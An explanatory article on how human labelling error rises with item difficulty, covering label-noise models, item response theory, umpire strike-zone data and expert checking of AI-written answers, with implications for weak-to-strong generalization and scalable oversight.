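# How human labelling error depends on item difficulty, and how statistical models of annotators capture it

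## Background: labels, annotators and two patterns of error

Labelling error is the mismatch between the answers people give when they sort or judge things and the correct answers. People make more of these errors on hard items than on easy ones. Test designers and statisticians studied this dependence on difficulty long before machine learning researchers did. It matters in machine learning because programs learn from labels that people supply, and in the oversight of AI systems because people may have to judge work they could not have done themselves.

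An *item* is one thing to label or judge, such as a photograph, a question or a chatbot's proposed answer. An *annotator* is a person who gives labels to items. Every item has a *true label*, the correct answer, and usually nobody knows it when the labelling takes place. (If somebody did, there would be little point in paying annotators.) *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) puts this in the notation of classical measurement theory:

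$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \epsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label of item $j$, $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives it on occasion $t$, and $\epsilon_{ijt}$ is the error. With the two possible answers coded as 0 and 1, the error is 0 for a correct label and +1 or −1 for a wrong one. The error has all three subscripts because some items are harder than others, some annotators are more reliable than others, and the same annotator may do worse on a bad day. According to the same paper, much of the machine-learning literature nonetheless treats labelling error as homogeneous or purely random.

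*A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) lists four sources of wrong labels: items that carry too little information, mistakes by experts, categories that are partly a matter of opinion, and faults in recording or transmitting the data. When the categories are partly a matter of opinion, an item may have no single true label. For example, two cardiologists who mark where each wave begins and ends on the same heart trace will often draw slightly different boundaries, and it isn't obvious that either of them is wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with small photographs labelled by paid annotators. The official label for a picture of a man holding a flatfish was "flatfish", but annotators tended to choose "man". Most of the theory assumes that each item has exactly one correct label.

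A learner trained on labels is a *student*, and the source of the labels is its *supervisor*, which can be one annotator, a group that votes, or another model. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, distinguishes a student's *risk*, which is how often its answers differ from the true labels, from its *disagreement rate*, which is how often they differ from the labels it receives, which may be wrong. Training can directly reduce only the disagreement rate, because the student is trained only on the supervisor's labels. Whether the risk also falls depends on the kind of errors in those labels.

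### Kinds of labelling error

The usual measure of a supervisor is accuracy, the share of items that it labels correctly. An accuracy of 80% on 1,000 items means 200 wrong labels, whichever items they are. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) treats the number of errors and their location as separate mechanisms. Uy considers a learner that requests labels for the items it is least sure of, which may well be the items that annotators also find hard. Such a learner may collect more wrong labels than it would from a random sample. Uy argues that, even with the same number of wrong labels, errors that follow a structured pattern may do more damage than errors placed at random.

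To talk about location one needs a model of how the chance of an error varies from item to item. The simplest model is *uniform noise*, labelling error with the same probability on every item. A slip of attention is the everyday case. Someone who has been sorting photographs all afternoon presses the wrong key about once in fifty pictures, and a sharp picture is as likely to suffer as a blurred one. Write $x$ for the features of an item, $y$ for its true label and $\tilde{y}$ for the label that the supervisor gives. Uniform noise then means

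$$P(\tilde{y} \neq y \mid x, y) = \eta$$

with one fixed rate $\eta$ for everything. Theorists also call this random classification noise. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, observed that computational linguists often assumed it tacitly when they worked with human annotations. The assumption is convenient, since many learners tolerate this sort of noise well if they have enough data.

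An annotator may also lean towards one category. Imagine a clerk who screens e-mail for spam and dreads losing a genuine message. The clerk mislabels 15% of the spam as genuine and only 1% of the genuine mail as spam. If those two rates are all there is to know, the noise *depends only on the true class*, and a small table of probabilities describes it completely:

$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i)$$

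Each entry is the chance that an item of true class $i$ receives label $j$. Real labels show biases of this kind. For example, the annotators hired by Wei and colleagues chose "automobile" more readily than "truck", and "horse" more readily than "deer". But the table gives every spam message the same 15% chance of being mislabelled, and a crude advertisement for pills is surely less likely to be mislabelled than a careful imitation of a letter from the bank. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes more generally that uniform and class-dependent models both ignore the properties of individual examples.

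*Difficulty-dependent error* is labelling error whose probability rises with the difficulty of the item. Ask somebody with school French whether a translation is right, and the verdict will be dependable for a menu and close to a guess for a commercial contract. The contract is beyond that person's skill, and paying closer attention will not help much. A property of the item itself can have the same effect, as with the blurry X-ray that *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) offers as its example. In symbols the fixed rate gives way to a function of the item,

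$$P(\tilde{y} \neq y \mid x, y) = \eta(x)$$

and $\eta(x)$ is larger where $x$ is harder.

Label noise is called *instance-dependent* if its rate varies with the item's features, whether or not those features relate to difficulty. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) built one artificial set of labels by flipping the answers on the shortest texts in each dataset. This noise is instance-dependent, but there is no reason to think the shortest texts were the hardest.

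Theorists usually model an item's difficulty by its closeness to the boundary between two classes. Items near the boundary can have very similar features but belong to different classes, and Diochnos notes that a human expert may find them especially hard to classify. Two standard models build on this idea. Under Massart noise, the error rate can vary between items but stays below a bound that is itself less than one half. Under Tsybakov noise, the rate can be arbitrarily close to one half, provided that items with such high rates are rare enough. Both models assume that the annotator does better than chance on every item, which is not guaranteed for real annotators.

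Difficulty also depends on who is attempting the item. The chess website Lichess rates its puzzles by how often human players solve them, but Burns and colleagues caution that puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for a model, and vice versa. Different items may therefore be hard for a supervisor and for a student.

Papers on label noise define the same terms differently, so it is safer to ask what the error rate depends on than to rely on the terms. By analogy with missing data, many papers sort label noise into "completely at random", "at random" and "not at random". Frénay and Kabán call errors that cluster near a class boundary "not at random", because their probability depends on the item's features. Diochnos calls the same errors "at random" and keeps "not at random" for labels that an adversary corrupts on purpose, but warns that no single version of the scheme is universally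 accepted.

In practice the two patterns occur together. In the model Beigman and Beigman Klebanov use, every annotator labels easy items correctly, but on hard items each annotator chooses independently at random, with probabilities set by his or her own leaning. Under this model, a leaning towards one category affects only the labels of hard items, so apparently class-dependent noise in a summary table may come almost entirely from those items. Wei and colleagues tested their own annotators' labels and rejected the hypothesis that the errors depended only on the true class.

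The two kinds of error also seem to differ in how easy they are to fix. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), which is about finding wrong labels automatically, describes random human slips as probably easy to fix and errors on items that are hard for people as apparently harder. The paper says this in passing and does not measure it, but the claim is plausible, because a careless label on a clear photograph stands out against the correct labels on similar photographs, while a wrong label on a confusing photograph may sit among others that are wrong for the same reason.

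### Supervisors A and B

In a made-up example, 1,000 items have two possible answers each, and 700 of the items are easy and 300 are hard. Supervisor A errs on 20% of both the easy and the hard items, while Supervisor B errs on 5% of the easy items and 55% of the hard ones.

| | Easy items (700) | Hard items (300) | All items (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong labels | 140 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
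| B: wrong labels | 35 (5%) | 165 (55%) | 200 (20%) |

Both supervisors are right 80% of the time, because overall error is a weighted average of the error in the two groups:

$$0.7 \times e_{\text{easy}} + 0.3 \times e_{\text{hard}} = 0.20$$

A satisfies the equation with error rates of 0.20 on both easy and hard items, and B with 0.05 on easy items and 0.55 on hard ones. A supervisor who made no errors on the easy items and got two thirds of the hard ones wrong would also satisfy it, as would one who made no errors on the hard items and got 200 of the easy ones wrong. We can't tell which of these patterns a supervisor follows from knowing only that they are 80% accurate.

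Counting errors by class would not distinguish A from B either. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for half of the items in each group, and each supervisor mislabels "yes" items as often as "no" items. Then A and B both mislabel 20% of the items in each class. Their class-by-class tables are identical, so someone who saw only those tables could reasonably mistake B's errors for uniform noise.

On the easy items, B makes a quarter as many errors as A. On the 300 hard items, B makes 165 errors, slightly more than the 150 or so expected from tossing a coin for each item. B therefore doesn't fit models that cap the error rate at one half, because an average of 55% over the hard items means that at least some of them have a rate above one half.

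B also breaks the condition that *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* places on instance-dependent noise. For every item, the chance of mislabelling it if its true answer were "no" and the chance if its true answer were "yes" must add up to less than 1. If B errs equally often in both directions on each item, the two chances each average 0.55 over the hard group, so their sum averages 1.10. The sum averages only 0.40 over all 1,000 items, but a low average is not enough, because the condition is meant to ensure that the labels are informative for each item.

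B is an exaggerated case. Real items do not divide neatly into easy and hard, and a supervisor's error rate usually rises gradually with difficulty. But we would expect a competent person working near the limit of their ability to do very well on easy items and poorly on hard ones.

### From labels to oversight

Two lines of AI research depend on supervisors whose labels are imperfect. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a strong student model outperforms the weak supervisor that labelled its training data. Burns and colleagues studied this by training large language models on labels from much smaller ones, which stood in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

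*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Such a method might have one model criticise another's answer, or break a hard judgement into smaller ones that a person can make.

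Weak-to-strong research mostly takes the supervisor's labels as given and studies what the student can learn from them, while scalable oversight tries to help the supervisor produce better labels. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) treats both as parts of the same problem of supervising reliably when the evaluator may be less capable than the system being evaluated. The methods are still largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

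Suppose a capable system produced the 1,000 items, the annotators label each one "acceptable" or "not acceptable", and somebody will train a student on those labels. A and B are equally accurate overall, and B is more reliable than A on 700 of the items, but B might still be a much worse overseer.

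## Item response curves: from ability and difficulty to the chance of an error

Supervisor B has an error rate of 5% on easy items and 55% on hard ones. Real items range more finely in difficulty, so to describe B more fully, we need a curve that gives the chance of an error at each level of difficulty. Test designers developed *item response theory* (IRT), a family of models that provide such curves, in the middle of the twentieth century. An IRT model calculates the chance of a correct answer from the person's *ability*, a number for how good they are at this kind of item, and from properties of the item, chiefly its *difficulty*. In labelling, the annotator takes the place of the test-taker.

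### The Rasch model

The simplest IRT model comes from Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician. He published it in a book in 1960, after research that Wright, in his *Foreword to Probabilistic Models*, dates to the years 1951 to 1959. Rasch, in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, explained it with two parts of an intelligence test, in which people completed number sequences and analysed geometric figures. He worked with odds, the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. (A person who is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1.) He assumed that the odds are the product of one number for the person, $\xi$, and one number for the easiness of the item, $\varepsilon$:

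$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \xi\,\varepsilon$$

Rasch assumed that if one item is twice as easy as another, everyone's odds of answering it correctly are twice as high. He conceded that this might seem "rather bold, possibly even artificial". His problem was that nobody can directly measure a person's chance of success on a single question. Researchers studying perception can present the same stimulus hundreds of times, but people remember a test question after a few repetitions. Labelling has the same problem because annotators remember photographs too.

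Taking logarithms turns the product into a difference. Write $\theta = \ln \xi$ for ability and $b = -\ln \varepsilon$ for difficulty, and the model becomes

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \theta - b, \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

The logarithm of the odds is called the *logit*, and ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. At zero logits the odds are even, so the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The right-hand formula is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* points out that this function is useful because the difference between ability and difficulty can be any number, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The model is also called the one-parameter logistic model because it describes each item by a single number, its difficulty.

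For an annotator with an ability of 1, the formula gives these values:

| Difficulty of the item | Ability minus difficulty | Odds of a correct answer | Chance of a correct answer | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| −1 | 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | −1 | 0.37 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 3 | −2 | 0.14 | 11.9% | 88.1% |

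Each row is one logit harder than the row above, which divides the odds of a correct label by about 2.7. The error rate rises much less evenly. It goes up 7 percentage points between difficulties −2 and −1, and 23 points between 0 and 1. It rises fastest where the item's difficulty is close to the annotator's ability.

### Supervisor B on the curve

We can place B on this curve if we assume that the 700 easy items are all equally difficult, and that the 300 hard items are too. B is right on 95% of the easy items, which gives log-odds of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$, and on 45% of the hard items, which gives $\ln(0.45/0.55) = -0.20$. The hard items are therefore about 3.1 logits harder than the easy ones, so B's odds of a correct answer are 23 times as high on an easy item as on a hard one.

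B would need to gain the same 3.1 logits of ability to be right on 95% of the hard items. The first logit alone would cut B's errors from 165 to about 93 on the hard items and from 35 to about 13 on the easy ones. After all 3.1 logits, B would make 15 errors on the hard items and about 2 on the easy ones. Anyone who wants 95% accuracy on the hard items therefore needs an annotator who is right on more than 98% of the whole set.

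Supervisor A does not fit the same curves. Under the Rasch model, the gap of 3.1 logits applies to every annotator, so someone who is right on 80% of the easy items should be right on only 15% of the hard ones. A is right on 80% of both. An annotator like A, who knows the answers but presses the wrong key one time in five, cannot exceed 80% accuracy however easy the items are. The usual IRT models leave out such careless errors. According to van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, Barton and Lord proposed a model with an upper limit in 1981 to allow for them, but it was never widely used.

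### Discrimination and the guessing floor

Rasch's model makes every item respond to ability in the same way. The two-parameter model drops this restriction by giving each item a *discrimination* $a$, a positive number for how sharply the item separates more able annotators from less able ones:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

With $a = 1$ for every item, this is the Rasch model again. Van der Linden traces the two-parameter structure to Frederic Lord, who used a slightly different S-shaped curve in 1952. Allan Birnbaum set out the logistic version in 1968.

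If one annotator's ability is one logit above an item's difficulty and another's is one logit below, they label the item correctly 88% and 12% of the time when its discrimination $a$ is 2. When $a$ is 0.5, they are right 62% and 38% of the time. As $a$ approaches zero, every annotator's chance of being right approaches 50%. This fits a two-choice question about a photograph so blurred that skill makes no difference.

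When items differ in discrimination, which of two items is harder can depend on the annotator's ability. Suppose one item has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, and a second has $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$. An annotator of ability −1 labels the first item correctly 38% of the time and the second 5% of the time. For an annotator of ability 2, the second item is easier, with 95% correct against 73% on the first. This can't happen under the Rasch model, which gives all items the same discrimination and so ranks their difficulty the same way for every annotator.

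Birnbaum also introduced the three-parameter model, which adds a *guessing floor* $c$, the lowest chance of a correct answer that the model allows, however hard the item:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The difficulty $b$ now marks the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is halfway between the floor and 1. With a floor of 0.5, that is 75%. Van der Linden reports that estimates of the floor are usually slightly lower than one divided by the number of options, the rate expected from random guessing. This is probably because people who don't know the answer rarely choose completely at random. Han notes in *Fixing c Parameter in 3PLM* that test developers sometimes add wrong options designed to attract weaker examinees.

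On easy items the three models differ little, but on very hard items they differ a great deal. For the annotator of ability 1, the chances of a correct answer are:

| Difficulty of the item | One-parameter | Two-parameter ($a=2$) | Three-parameter ($a=1$, $c=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 98% | 94% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 12% | 2% | 56% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.03% | 51% |

### Scores below one half

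Rasch himself pointed out that, under his model, every person's chance of a correct answer falls towards zero as items become harder. That makes sense for open questions, since people rarely complete a difficult number sequence by luck. But labelling usually offers a short list of options, and with two options, someone who knows nothing about the item can guess at random and be right half of the time. Someone who is right much less often than that must prefer the wrong answer for some reason. A score reliably below one half is therefore evidence that the item misleads the annotator, not merely that the annotator is ignorant.

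In a well-known example, Hans Rosling, co-founder of Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that publishes statistics on global development, gave his global health students five pairs of countries, one Asian and one European in each, and asked which had twice the child mortality of the other. On average, the students got fewer right than the 2.5 expected from choosing at random, and Rosling concluded that preconceived ideas were behind their answers. Professors at the same university scored about as well as random choice. In a larger study in 2017, Gapminder found that 15% of respondents got all twelve of its questions wrong, which is almost impossible by chance.

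B's 45% accuracy on the hard items is less clear-cut. Those 300 labels alone are not enough to be confident that anything misled B, because a person tossing a coin would get 165 or more wrong about one time in twenty. Even if B's true accuracy is 45%, it may vary between items. B might guess on 240 of the hard items and be right on only a quarter of the other 60, which also gives 135 correct answers out of 300. Reversing B's labels on those 60 items would make 75% of them correct, but someone would first have to identify them.

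A *below-chance item* is a two-choice item that most annotators get wrong, so adding more votes tends to confirm the wrong answer. The one- and two-parameter models allow such items but treat them simply as very hard ones. A three-parameter model with a floor of 0.5 rules them out. Van der Linden objects to a floor of zero where people can plainly guess, and says that even a rough value somewhat above zero would be easier to defend. For two-choice labelling, though, the natural floor of 0.5 would prevent the model from reproducing B's results.

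A compromise is to set the floor at 0.4 and the discrimination at 1. B's 95% accuracy on easy items then puts B's ability 2.4 logits above their difficulty, and B's 45% on hard items puts it 2.4 logits below theirs. The gap between easy and hard items is therefore 4.8 logits instead of 3.1, and B would need to gain that much ability to label the hard items as accurately as the easy ones. With a floor of 0.45, the hard items would have to be infinitely hard. The figure of 3.1 logits is calculated correctly, but it depends on the Rasch model being the right one.

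### What the models assume

All three models give each annotator a single ability, which is reasonable for a narrow task but doubtful for a broad one. An annotator who checks translations may be excellent on contracts and poor on slang, and a colleague may be the reverse, so no single ranking of the two would be right for both kinds of text. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) loosened the assumption by adding a separate correction for each class to each annotator's ability. On photographs of animals that resemble one another, models with these corrections recovered the true labels better than versions without them. The models with corrections also included a table of the wrong classes that each annotator tends to choose, so the corrections may not account for all of the improvement.

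The models also assume that answers are independent given ability and difficulty. Rasch expected psychologists to find this startling, because answers to two test questions are usually correlated. He attributed the correlation to differences between people. An able person tends to get both questions right and a weak person tends to get both wrong, but among people of the same ability the correlation should nearly vanish.

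In labelling, the assumption that annotators err independently of each other is the more worrying part. Two annotators may misread the same ambiguous instruction or look up the same mistaken web page. Suppose each has a 55% chance of an error on every hard item. If they err independently, both are wrong on about 30% of the hard items. If one shared cause produces all their errors, both are wrong on 55%, even though their individual accuracies are the same.

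Finally, the curve can only rise with ability, since discrimination has to be positive. Some items don't follow this pattern, such as a choice between two chess moves where one wins a queen but loses the game five moves later. A beginner picks at random and is right half the time, a club player takes the queen, and a master sees the trap. The true curve for this item dips before it rises, and none of the three formulas can produce that shape. The models can only rate the club player below the beginner or fit the item badly. A mistake in the answer key has a similar effect, because better annotators then seem to be wrong more often.

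These failures matter more for hard items than for easy ones. Nearly everybody labels easy items correctly, so shared misreadings and traps cause few errors there. An IRT model fitted to a whole set of labels may therefore look good overall and still be wrong about the hard items.

### Fixing the scale and fitting the curves

The Rasch formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 5 to every annotator's ability and every item's difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no data could distinguish the two sets of numbers. Researchers therefore have to fix the origin of the scale by convention. Rasch suggested choosing one item as the standard and expressing the easiness of all others as multiples of it. Today, researchers commonly set the average ability to 0. In the two- and three-parameter models, the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every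 discrimination and halving every ability and difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually fix the unit by setting the variance of the abilities to 1.

A difficulty of 2 therefore means nothing on its own. Van der Linden explains that a person who is among the most able in one study and the least able in another will have a positive ability in the first and a negative ability in the second, without having changed. Two labelling projects must share some annotators or items before their difficulties can be compared. Changing the origin doesn't affect the statement that B's odds are 23 times better on easy items, because that statement is about probabilities.

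Fixing the origin and the unit does not always determine the guessing floor. *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (2009) describes two researchers who analyse the same test with different versions of the three-parameter model and reach opposite conclusions about whether the students guess.

When an answer key exists, fitting begins by marking every label right or wrong. A computer program then searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable, or combines the pattern with prior assumptions about the likely range of values. For the Rasch model there is a shortcut. Take two items, and look only at the people who got exactly one of them right. Rasch showed that the share who succeeded on the first item rather than the second depends only on the easiness of the two items:

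$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}$$

The abilities cancel out, so the share should be the same in any group of people, apart from chance variation. This gives a test of the model, which it would fail for supervisors A and B. When they get exactly one right out of an easy item and a hard item, it is the easy one 96% of the time for B but only half of the time for A.

Even with an answer key, it is difficult to estimate how hard a very hard item is, because so few people get it right. Van der Linden illustrates the two-parameter model with a test of body height, in which 214 students said whether statements such as "I bump my head quite often" were true of them. One statement, which only 15 students endorsed, had an estimated location of 6.18 with a standard error of 2.19. The statements that he kept had standard errors between 0.09 and 0.90.

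Labelling projects seldom have close to 214 answers per item. Wullschleger and colleagues used one set of 50,000 photographs with three labels each, 150,000 in total, from 747 annotators. The three-parameter model has 150,000 unknowns for the items alone, plus 747 abilities. Van der Linden's minimum requirement is at least as many success probabilities as unknowns, which the model doesn't meet here even if the answer key is perfect. Prior assumptions have to supply the missing information, so the estimated difficulty of a single photograph may depend as much on those assumptions as on its three labels.

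Without an answer key, nobody can mark the labels right or wrong beforehand, so the fitting procedure has to estimate the true labels along with everything else. Wullschleger and colleagues fitted the models with and without the key. On most of their six datasets, the two fits gave closely matching abilities. The difficulties matched less consistently, and the guessing floor was the hardest to recover without the key.

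## Measured human error on easier and harder items

People mislabel hard items more often than easy ones, but this is true by definition if "hard" just means "often mislabelled". To test the claim, we need to measure difficulty separately from the errors we want to explain.

Counting errors can even make items look hard when they aren't. If five annotators like Supervisor A each had a 20% chance of mislabelling any item, independently of one another, we would expect no errors on about 328 of 1,000 items and three or more errors on about 58. Someone who sorted the items by number of errors would call those 58 hard and find an error rate of at least 60% on them. But all the items are equally hard, and five new annotators of the same kind would mislabel those 58 about 20% of the time, the same as the rest.

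One safeguard is to sort the items with one group of annotators and measure errors with another. If the second group also does badly on the supposedly hard items, luck can't explain the result. Using a very large group also guards against luck. In *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2018) used about 1,000 paid online workers for each of 180 pairs of sentences and 134 phrases from film reviews. For the pairs, the workers said whether the first sentence made the second definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. The researchers estimated each item's difficulty with a three-parameter item response model. In the easiest published example, with a difficulty of −2.74, workers judged whether a little girl eating a sucker is a child eating candy.

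With 1,000 answers per item, chance has little influence on these difficulties, but they summarize the workers' errors and so can't explain them. Lalor and colleagues instead used the difficulties to predict the errors of neural networks. This isn't circular, because the networks' answers played no part in estimating the difficulties. The networks also did worse on the items that were hard for people.

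An item may also have a high difficulty because the answer key is flawed. One review phrase, "Still, it gets the job done - a sleepy afternoon rental", has the official label "negative" and a difficulty of 1.78. The workers could choose from five answers, and Lalor and colleagues counted "neutral" as positive, so a worker who sensibly called this lukewarm praise neutral was marked wrong. The hardest example, at 2.05, is a remark that perhaps no film has more literally shown the road to hell to be paved with good intentions. Its official label is "positive", but workers who took it for an insult were probably right.

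### Measures of difficulty that do not count errors

The cleanest measure of difficulty is a physical property of the item, such as a picture's contrast or an object's distance from a line, because it can be recorded without using anyone's answers. But such properties exist only for perceptual tasks, not for tasks like answering legal questions, and they usually capture only one of several sources of difficulty.

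One can estimate how hard a knowledge question is by how much training a person needs to answer it. A question for specialist doctors should be harder than one for medical students. This method gives only a few broad levels and doesn't rank the items within a level. It also doesn't put different subjects on one scale, because a contract lawyer and a surgeon would disagree about which of their exams is harder.

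People can also rate the items' difficulty before anybody labels them. However, the raters may be experts who have forgotten what confuses a beginner. Ratings are especially poor at finding items on which labellers do worse than chance, since a question that misleads people often looks easy to them.

The time experts need is a more objective measure of difficulty. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, uses it for HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. According to *Think Fast* (2026), 140 skilled people made 563 attempts at these tasks. The published length of a task is the geometric mean of its successful attempt times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is.

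Failed attempts do not count towards a task's recorded length. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, and left out failures, attempts on tasks outside the study and attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools. Suppose that ten people try a task, two finish it in three hours, and eight give up after a full day. Its recorded length is three hours, the same as for a routine job that all ten finish in three hours. Recorded time thus understates the difficulty of the tasks at which people most often fail. Recorded time can also overstate difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because the participants knew less about the background to each task. Some long tasks are also merely tedious, like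 copying out 500 addresses.

Finally, researchers can pick items on which a machine fails. This measures what is hard for the machine, without using human errors. It also tends to pick out items with a wrong answer key, because a machine that answers such an item correctly is marked wrong.

### Umpires at the edge of the strike zone

Some of the best data with a physical measure of difficulty comes from baseball. When the batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate must call it a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. The strike zone is an imaginary box as wide as the plate, reaching from below the batter's kneecaps to the middle of the torso. Cameras or radar record where each pitch went, and pitches nearer the edge of the zone are harder to call.

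Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024), in *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*, analysed 3,001,019 calls that 121 major-league umpires made between 2008 and 2015. They give the umpires' average accuracy as 85% to 90%. Their model is a logistic curve like those of item response theory, with a measured distance in place of an estimated difficulty:

$$P(\text{strike call}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(d-\alpha)}}$$

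Here $d$ is the distance of the pitch from the centre of the zone, adjusted for the zone's shape, and $\alpha$ is the distance at which the umpire calls a strike half the time. $\beta$ sets how sharply the umpire switches from calling strikes to calling balls as the distance grows.

The curve gives the chance of a strike call, and whether that call is an error depends on the rulebook. Umpires called too wide a zone, about 2 feet across in 2008 and 1.9 feet in 2015, compared with 1.42 feet in the rulebook. If $\alpha$ had coincided with the rulebook's edge, the error rate would have peaked there at 50%.

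Umpires therefore wrongly called strikes on most pitches in a strip just outside the plate. In 2015, at the height where the called zone was widest, this strip averaged nearly 3 inches wide per side if we go by the centre of the ball, or about an inch and a half if a pitch counts as a strike whenever any part of the ball touches the zone. Under either definition, the pitches in the strip were below-chance items. Umpires usually called pitches at a similar distance inside the edge correctly, because there the same leaning towards strikes led to the right call.

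Monitoring and training made the umpires more consistent and brought their strike zones closer to the rulebook's. Their tendency to call a wider and taller zone for the home team's pitcher stayed about the same. Flannagan and colleagues conclude that incentives to be more accurate do not necessarily reduce bias.

Called Third's *The Anatomy of a Missed Call*, an April 2026 analysis on an independent baseball website, gives accuracy at each distance, though it is a less authoritative source. It covers 379,155 calls from the 2025 season, of which 7.2% were wrong.

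| Distance from the edge of the zone | Correct calls | Wrong calls |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 inches | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 2 to 3 inches | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| 1.5 to 2 inches | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| 1 to 1.5 inches | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 to 1 inch | 68.6% | 31.4% |
| Less than 0.5 inches | 60.1% | 39.9% |

Accuracy falls in fairly even steps of 6 to 10 percentage points, although the website calls this a cliff. About nine pitches per game, or about 6% of the calls, fall within half an inch of the edge. Umpires get 40% of these wrong, which accounts for about a third of the 10.9 wrong calls in an average game.

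On these figures, error on the hardest pitches approaches chance but doesn't reach it. However, each row combines pitches just inside the zone with pitches just outside, so an average of 60% correct could reflect 75% on one side of the line and 45% on the other. Some imbalance is likely, because umpires in 2025 wrongly called 6.3 balls and 4.6 strikes per game. Called Third also measures distance from the centre of the ball but counts a strike if any part of the ball touches the zone, so the real boundary may lie about an inch and a half outside the line in the table.

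How hard a pitch is to call depends on the catcher as well as on its distance from the edge of the strike zone. On pitches within an inch and a half of the edge, umpires called strikes 51.7% of the time with the best catchers and 33.0% with the worst, because some catchers are better at making a doubtful pitch look like a strike. A physical measure of difficulty, such as distance, can therefore miss a large influence on errors even when it is accurate and independent of them.

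The share of hard items affects overall accuracy too. FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 1* reports that umpires were right on 92.8% of calls in 2023 and 92.5% in 2024, the first fall since measurement began. Because the share of pitches near the edge changes from year to year, it advises readers to look at those pitches instead. The effect can be large. Supervisor B is right 80% of the time when 30% of items are hard. With the same skill, B would be right 75% of the time if 40% were hard, and 90% if 10% were.

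### People who check long answers

Overseers of AI systems mostly have to judge text, but far fewer studies measure people's errors on this task. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of questions with long answers, some correct and some flawed. For several of the datasets, it also reports how well people with relevant expertise could tell correct answers from flawed ones. The topics include programming, law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. For the last three, people judged language models' arguments sentence by sentence.

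| What people checked | Correct ones accepted | Flawed ones accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs for competition problems | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 93% | 8% | 92% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 99% | 13% | 92% |
| Sentences about surgery | 92% | 10% | 91% |
| Sentences about law | 96% | 18% | 90% |
| Answers to selected medical exam questions | 92% | 56% | 58% |

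The surgery figures are for a majority vote of three clinicians. In the medical exam row, a single clinician judged 222 answers from OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The clinician accepted 57 of the 62 correct answers and about 89 of the 160 flawed ones, for an overall accuracy of 58%, a little better than tossing a coin. Rejecting every answer would have given an accuracy of 72%, because most of the answers were flawed.

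Recchia and colleagues chose the medical questions so that GPT-4 would get 80% of them wrong according to the exam's answer key. For the flawed programs, they took only those whose bug GPT-4 had missed. People found almost all of those bugs but found the medical questions very hard, even though both sets were selected for GPT-4's errors. A likely reason is that programmers can run a program and see it fail, while clinicians have no equivalent way to check a diagnosis.

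The clinician's error rate on flawed medical answers was 56%, but the uncertainty range of about 48% to 63% includes 50%, so we can't conclude that it was worse than chance. The rate also reflects a strong bias towards accepting answers, although the clinician had some ability to tell correct answers from flawed ones and accepted the correct ones much more often. The programmers showed no such bias. This fits Beigman and Beigman Klebanov's model, in which an annotator's bias affects only the labels of hard items.

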